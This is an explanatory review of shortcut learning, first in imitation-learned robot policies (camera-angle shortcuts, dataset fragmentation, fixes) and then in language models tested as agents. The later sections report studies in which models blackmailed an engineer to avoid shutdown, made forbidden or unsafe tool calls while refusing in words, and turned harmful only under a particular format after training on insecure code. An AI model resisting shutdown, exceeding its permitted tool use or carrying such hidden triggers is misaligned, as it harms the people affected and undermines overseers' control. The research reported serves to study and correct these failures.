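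The policies in this section are trained by imitation learning, not with rewards. A person steers a robot arm by remote control while cameras record it, and a network learns to predict the person's next movements from the images and a written instruction. If the network builds on a pretrained image-and-text model, it is called a vision-language-action model. Training diversity matters for much the same reason as it does with rewards. If two rules predict the recorded movements equally well, the recordings contain no evidence of which one the engineers want.

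*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of over a million recordings from many laboratories. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one part of OXE and the can task occurs only in another, so the policies probably recognized the setting and did what robots usually do there. Relying on an irrelevant feature in this way is called shortcut learning.

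### Two cameras and two tasks

Suppose a cup and a sponge are always on the table, and the robot has to pick up whichever one the instruction names. Engineers film every cup demonstration from the left and every sponge demonstration from the right. Both the task and the camera vary, but a policy can match every recording while ignoring the instruction, by reaching for the cup when the image comes from the left and the sponge when it comes from the right.

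Mutual information measures how much one factor reveals about another:

I(task; camera) = Σ p(task, camera) × log₂ [p(task, camera) / (p(task) × p(camera))]

Only two combinations occur here, each half the time. Each contributes ½ × log₂(½ / ¼), or ½ bit, so the total is 1 bit, exactly enough to identify one of two tasks. If the engineers film both tasks equally often from both sides, all four combinations have a probability of ¼, so every logarithm is zero and the camera's position gives no information about the task.

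Suppose another laboratory contributes recordings of a third task, picking up a towel, all filmed from overhead. The table covers the case where the tasks are equally common and nothing else in the image identifies them.

| Recordings | Variety of tasks (bits) | Revealed by the camera | Left for the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup from the left, sponge from the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both tasks from both sides | 1 | 0 | 1 |
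| Cup from the left, sponge from the right, towel from overhead | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |
| Cup from the left, sponge from the right, towel from both sides | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

The overhead recordings add a task and an angle, but the camera angle still identifies every task. Filming the towel task from both the left and the right works better because the policy then has to use the instruction to choose between two tasks, although the angle still rules out the third.

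The value in the last column is also an upper limit on how much higher a policy's training loss must be if it ignores the instruction. *APT* (2026) proves that if the image leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, the best image-only policy has a training loss within ε of that of the best policy using both image and instruction. It then argues that training favours the image-only policy because it is simpler, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

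Ordinary tests can miss this because they keep the same pairings as the training data. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that never received instructions succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a policy that did.

### Little variety within datasets, large gaps between them

Xing and colleagues blame two properties of pooled robot data: each sub-dataset contains little variety, and the sub-datasets differ greatly from one another. They call the second property fragmentation. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or cameras in common, they show that

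2 × I(task; camera) / [H(task) + H(camera)] = 4 / (D + 4)

H is entropy, the measure of variety in the table above. D is the total of the task and camera entropies within the sub-datasets, assuming that task and camera are independent there. With one task and one camera per sub-dataset, D is 0 and the ratio is 1. If each sub-dataset has two tasks and two cameras in all combinations, D is 4 and the ratio falls to 0.5. The camera still identifies the sub-dataset, which is 1 bit of information, but the policy needs the instruction to tell that sub-dataset's two tasks apart.

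Another formula in the paper gives an upper limit on the ratio when sub-datasets overlap. The limit reaches zero once they share all their tasks and cameras, but this is wrong if the proportions differ. Suppose one laboratory spends 90 per cent of its recordings on the cup and films 90 per cent from the left, choosing the task and the camera independently. A second laboratory does the same with 10 per cent for each. Both laboratories use all the same tasks and cameras, yet guessing the task from the camera works 82 per cent of the time across the combined data, and the camera gives 0.32 bits of information about the task. Engineers therefore have to check how often each combination occurs, not just whether it occurs.

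To measure variety in OXE, Xing and colleagues took 27 sub-datasets that developers commonly use for training. They converted the first image of each recording into a list of numbers with pretrained vision networks, then calculated

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t × distance²)

over pairs of images. With t set to 20, nearly identical images count almost fully and clearly different ones hardly count at all. A dataset of k equally common and very different images would score about k. Every sub-dataset scored far below standard image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, which covers 564 scenes and 1,417 camera viewpoints according to *DROID* (2024), was several orders of magnitude less varied.

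The sub-datasets also formed largely separate clusters. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset. That count may exaggerate the separation if it treats different wordings of an instruction as different tasks, and the researchers did find that instructions were similar in meaning across sub-datasets. The images differed much more, which the researchers suspect makes visual shortcuts easier to learn.

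Some sub-datasets are fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, people changed the background as they moved around, and the task changed at the same times. In another sub-dataset, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it carried no information about the task.

These measurements show that OXE offers many opportunities for shortcuts, but Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which ones the trained policies use. They also did not measure the variety of object positions.

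### Swapping the camera angles

Controlled experiments in the LIBERO simulator provide more direct evidence. A robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and each task had its own starting position for the bowl and a matching instruction. During training, Xing and colleagues paired one group of tasks with one range of camera angles and another group with a different range, then swapped the ranges in testing.

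The researchers tested three policies, including π0, a large model already trained on many robot recordings. Widening each range of angles or moving the two ranges closer together reduced all three policies' reliance on the shortcut and raised their success on swapped pairings above zero. Adding more bowl positions to each group helped the two policies that received instructions but not the one that worked from images alone. The researchers chose the ranges to capture the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so the results don't show how much variety a real dataset needs.

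Another test increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. One policy's success on the test pairings of task and angle fell to zero. The policy could identify each of the ten tasks from the angle alone, so it didn't need the instruction. With only two angles, five tasks shared each angle, and the policy needed the instruction to tell them apart.

### Bridging recordings and edited images

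Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two tasks with a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations per task and filming each task from a different camera. Both target objects were always on the table. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per pairing of task and camera. People watched the videos and gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong object, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise.

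| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object served as a bridge, like the towel filmed from both sides. Each of the original two tasks still appeared from only one camera, but the policy could no longer choose correctly from the camera alone. The bridged policy also had more demonstrations to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bridge. However, more recordings of the original pairings would probably not have helped much, because the policy could still have used the same shortcut.

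The artificial views came from an image generator that redrew each picture as if the other camera had taken it. This method needs no new demonstrations, but it worked less well. The researchers also cut objects out of the images and pasted them into each other's scenes. This reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation, where they did not focus on task success. A likely drawback is that the recorded movement still fits the original object, and a grip that works on a banana may not work on a watermelon. The researchers have not tested either kind of editing on a collection as large as OXE.

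Edited images may do little good if they come from the wrong recordings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, repeated the LIBERO test with a policy that never succeeded on swapped pairings and did the wrong group's task 73 per cent of the time. They then added recordings from other robot datasets, with altered angles, backgrounds, lighting and image noise. Success on familiar pairings rose from 68 to 82 per cent, but on swapped pairings the policy succeeded only 2 per cent of the time and still did the wrong group's task 69 per cent of the time. The extra images were varied, but each LIBERO task still appeared only from its original range of angles.

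The same altered recordings helped much more when the researchers changed what the network learned from them. They first trained an encoder, a network that summarizes a video clip, to produce similar summaries of the same clip under different alterations. The policy then learned to predict the encoder's summary of the next few moments, while another training term discouraged it from using features tied to the camera or background. Success on swapped pairings rose to 58 per cent, and the shortcut rate fell to 5 per cent. A version trained without the prediction task did about as well on both measures, so the prediction was not what removed the shortcut. The full method succeeded on only 66 per cent of familiar pairings, compared with 82 per cent for the policy that just trained on the extra images.

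### Different policies trained on the same recordings

The recordings alone do not determine whether a policy learns the shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on two LIBERO tasks filmed from widely separated angles. They counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. The table gives results on swapped pairings, averaged over three training runs, before and after a repair called task scrubbing.

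| Policy | Success | Shortcut rate | Success after scrubbing | Shortcut rate after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |

SmolVLA never took the shortcut, although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. But it failed nine times out of ten, so a low shortcut rate doesn't mean a policy can do the task.

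Xing and colleagues recommend fixing the factors that are hard to vary and systematically varying the rest, and they cite π0.5 as a successful policy whose developers collected data this way. Yet after further training on two tasks with two angles, π0.5 took the shortcut every time. This complicates their advice, because good variety in the original training may not protect a policy that is later trained on a narrow dataset.

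Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features. Training improves the classifier while also adjusting the image-processing layers to make its predictions fail. This keeps the image features shifting, so the instruction becomes a more stable indicator of the task. The method doesn't erase the task information, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the images.

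In tests on a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues tied each task to a cup colour and a background. When they swapped these pairings, a variant of SmolVLA took the shortcut in every trial before scrubbing and succeeded in every one afterwards. These results may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by its success on swapped pairings. Engineers who have only the original recordings can't do this, and Gerigk and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable alternative way to choose the strength. They also tested only two tasks at a time.

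Making a policy rely more on language could backfire when the policy uses words as a shortcut. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that had learned to associate "red" with moving down, because the red object was always at the bottom in training. When the researchers moved it to the top, the word could still trigger the downward movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) therefore tries to make policies use instructions more to find objects in the image, while suppressing the direct link from words to movements. Engineers can also break this link in the data by recording red objects in different places.

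### Which kinds of variety help

Other researchers have found that variety helps a lot, especially variety in training environments. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) recommends collecting data in as many environments as possible, with one object in each. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that scores for pouring water rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. With sixteen environments, using four objects in each rather than one made no difference. About 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments were enough for roughly 90 per cent success with new objects in new environments.

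This is compatible with the warning about fragmentation, even though each object appears in only one environment, because the robot has the same job everywhere. Recognizing the kitchen gives it no reason to act differently than it would in the office. A link between two factors becomes a shortcut when the policy can use one of them in place of information it needs to choose its action.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, compared kinds of variety while holding the amount of data constant. They drew three samples, each a tenth of a large dataset recorded on one type of robot, and trained a policy on each. They then trained each policy further on the same four real tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich, and scored its performance from 0 to 1.

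| Sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the settings | 0.33 |
| The tenth of the tasks most relevant to the tests | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The most varied sample did best even though only 59 per cent of its recordings contained the skills the tests needed, against 71 per cent for the sample of relevant tasks. In tests with new objects and surroundings, it beat the sample with few settings by 0.13 and the one with few tasks by 0.08. Shi and colleagues conclude that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills. The difference between those margins is modest, and choosing fewer settings probably also removed some skills, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effects of scenes and skills.

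*EgoHumanoid* (2026) also supports varying the scenes. It combined 100 robot demonstrations with 300 human ones and varied only the number of places where the people worked. The score in a new place rose steadily with the number of places and reached 82.5 per cent with three. The 57.5 per cent baseline used only the robot demonstrations, so part of the total gain may come from having more data. *EgoVerse* (2026) likewise found that more scenes improved predictions in unseen ones, though it measured errors on recorded movements rather than a robot's success.

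Camera position is harder to cover than background. In *RoboLab* (2026), changing the background and table textures lowered performance by less than 5 per cent, but success often required the robot's wrist camera to stay close to its usual position. The policy OpenVLA-OFT, which Kim and colleagues used for comparison, succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time with new backgrounds and 10.4 per cent with new camera positions. Recording such a policy's tasks against more backgrounds would probably help little.

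Variety among demonstrators can make learning harder. Suppose two people move a cup along the same path, one twice as fast as the other. A network that predicts the next second of movement then has two different targets for the same image. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the typical speed for each image, then stretched or compressed the recorded movements to match it. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as using two and a half times as much data in the first stage of training. They kept differences in the path, because it may be useful to have examples of going around an object on either side. The experiment therefore shows that inconsistent speed lowers performance, but it doesn't show that using fewer demonstrators would help.

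The evidence is mixed on whether training on many types of robot helps a policy adapt to a new one. Shi and colleagues compared a policy first trained on a single type of robot with one trained on OXE, which covers 22. They then trained both on a simulated arm that was in OXE but new to the single-robot policy. With 125 demonstrations per task, the OXE policy was slightly better. At 250 they were level, and with more data the single-robot policy was ahead. On a real two-armed robot, the single-robot policy averaged 0.43 and the OXE policy 0.38, a difference small enough to be chance. The results show that a policy can adapt to a new robot without having trained on many types, but because the datasets also differed in quality and consistency, they don't show that training on many types is useless. In one test by OXE's creators, which *HubEgo-100K* cites, training on data pooled from different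 robots raised a policy's success rate from 27.3 to 75.8 per cent on skills missing from its own robot's data.

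## Language models trained to behave well in conversation and tested as agents

Some robot policies learned to identify a task from the camera angle because engineers had filmed each task from only one side. Safety training for language models can leave a similar gap when developers train a model on many conversations in which it declines harmful requests, then deploy it as an agent that reads files, sends emails and changes records. The agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands that another program carries out.

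If every safety example is a conversation without tools, "decline harmful requests" and "decline harmful requests in conversation" fit the examples equally well. Adding conversations on more subjects won't distinguish the two rules, just as adding more monsters and platforms to CoinRun didn't help while the coin stayed at the end of the level. But the rule learned in CoinRun, running right, still applied after the coin was moved. A rule that covers only conversations doesn't apply to tool use, so the model's behaviour as an agent depends on the rest of its training.

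### Claude 4 and the blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude models and other companies' models as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some models took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the Claude 4 models' failures mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Such training had been enough for earlier models because people mostly used them for chat.

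The researchers also considered the possibilities that safety training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour or that training in other skills had harmful side effects. They reject both explanations, partly because a model's behaviour kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But that test used only environments meant to teach harmless behaviour, so it provides little evidence about side effects from training in other skills.

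To fill the gap, they then added tool descriptions to some conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. They also made the system prompts (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) longer and more varied. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it. When training included these examples, the model improved faster on three agent tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

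Kutasov and colleagues call the benefit substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results. They describe the changes to tools and system prompts together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. The original conversations already covered many topics, and varying the setting helped further, which counts against any general claim that diverse training doesn't work.

The tests don't establish what goal Claude had, so blackmail to avoid shutdown isn't clear evidence of goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal. The prompts gave the model a strong goal, and models that chose blackmail often cited that goal as their reason. The researchers suspect that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other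 than Claude, which fits this explanation.

Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This drop also fits the explanation, although the material may simply have taught the model better values.

### When conversation alone was enough

Another experiment complicates the case for adding tools. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several sets of written examples. Some showed an agent in a dilemma much like those in the tests. Others were ordinary conversations in which a user asked for advice about a dilemma they faced. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions across the three agent tests. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

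| Additional training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Agent dilemmas in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Agent dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 3% |
| A larger set of these explained examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

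The advice examples contained no tool use, yet they worked as well as a set of agent examples 28 times as large. In the rewriting step, Claude revised each answer to match Anthropic's principles more closely. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a lot, and examples close to the test helped little when they showed only the right action.

These results make it less likely that the absence of tools alone caused the original failures. The advice examples also resembled the tests, because the people in them could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or escaping supervision. The earlier conversations may have lacked such dilemmas, or good explanations of how to handle them.

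The advice-trained model also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas similar to the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test may therefore be weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere if developers have trained it on similar examples.

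Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, using tests it designed, and other laboratories may get different results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original tests, but the researchers caution that it might still cause harm in situations the tests don't cover. In later work, Anthropic searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and again found concerning behavior by agents.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

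In *Behavior Beyond Text*, independent researchers Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat and tool use more directly by testing five open-weight models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for plain chat and another for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as a trade order without the required approval.

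| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The last column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat, so seldom refusing doesn't in itself give a model a bad score. But a model can score well by seldom using tools. Command R called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

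The two versions of a request also differed in wording, because the version for tools named the tool to use. An earlier study, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), suggests that naming the tool matters little for most models. It tested six leading models with simulated tools, using some requests that named a tool and others that described only the goal. The difference significantly affected only GPT-5.2.

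Cartagena and Teixeira also looked for runs in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused in its final answer. Even when the system prompt included an instruction to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool, they found 219 such cases in about 4,500 runs. When the prompt instead encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 79 per cent of the runs where it refused in words (211 of 266), compared with 7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

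The researchers scored the answer that came after all the tool calls, so a model might have looked up private records before deciding not to share them. That is still a failure if the model wasn't allowed to look them up, but it differs from refusing a request while knowingly carrying it out.

Claude's apparent safety also came largely from not calling tools. With a neutral system prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other models. But it called no tool in 74 per cent of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time.

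Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the networks. They averaged a model's internal activations over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and used the difference between the averages to measure its tendency to refuse. In four of the five models, this measure was lower when tools were available. In a randomly chosen pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run has the lower value 76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

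Restoring the value from the chat version prevented between 13 and 90 per cent of the unsafe calls. In most of these cases the model stopped calling the tool rather than switching to a safer call. The weaker tendency to refuse therefore explains part of the gap, but only a small part in most models.

Neither study trained its models, so neither can show that chat-only safety training caused the difference. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests this more directly, with a pilot experiment that trained several small models to refuse harmful requests in text. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still used tools normally for the harmless requests tested. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its use of tools for harmless requests fell to 80.7 per cent. The pilot had only one training run per model, but it suggests that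 refusal learned in text can carry over to tools.

### Bad behaviour tied to a format

Researchers can test the effect of training data more directly by choosing the data themselves. Earlier work found that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed such code with harmless conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly.

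When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training examples, GPT-4o almost never gave a harmful answer to the plain questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in a Python template, 22.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2 per cent of GPT-4.1's were harmful. The harmless training examples were all conversations and the insecure ones were all code, so the models could fit both by behaving differently in each format.

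A similar link formed when the good and bad examples looked much more alike. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful.

The order of training made a large difference. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, 0.41 per cent of its answers in the Python template were harmful. This was about ten times the rate without the template but far below the rates after mixed training, so the good behaviour learned in conversation had mostly carried over to the coding format.

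These experiments deliberately trained the models to behave badly, using supervised examples and no reinforcement learning. The tests were questions in an unusual format, not agent tasks. The results show that a model can behave badly in a particular format and still pass ordinary tests, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

### Do more environments make better agents?

Developers also want an agent's skills to carry over to unfamiliar tools and tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning in one of five text environments, then tested them in all five. The environments included a shopping site, a simulated household and a grid world.

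Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training. In the other four environments, the average change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Some individual losses were much larger. For example, the larger model's shopping score fell from 29 to 10 after training in the grid world.

Differences in difficulty within one environment hindered generalization much less. After the larger model trained on only the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17 to 78. Adding harder tasks to a familiar environment may therefore improve generalization less than adding a new environment. Xi and colleagues report that training on a mixture of environments gave consistently strong results.

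*Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from none to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, with smaller gains after that. Part of the improvement may come from the additional training tasks that new environments usually bring.

The choice of training environments matters as well as their number. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) first taught Llama 3.1 8B the basics from example runs. They then trained a separate copy in each of four environments and tested each copy in the other three. Success fell in all twelve combinations of training and test environment.

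Training on tasks that resembled the test did not necessarily reduce the loss in performance. The model completed 18 per cent of the tasks in a simulated science laboratory before this training, 10 per cent after training on similar tasks in a simulated household, and 13 per cent after training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent keeps more of its skills when the training environment gives it more information to sort through and requires longer plans. They call the evidence indicative because they had only four environments to compare.

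They tested the first part of this idea by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half the training episodes, much as roboticists add random textures to simulated images. In a version of the model that had not learned from the example runs, training on Sokoban lowered success at shopping from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent. With the irrelevant text, success fell only to 24.8 per cent. But when this version trained on shopping or household tasks, the added text lowered its success at Sokoban by two or three percentage points.
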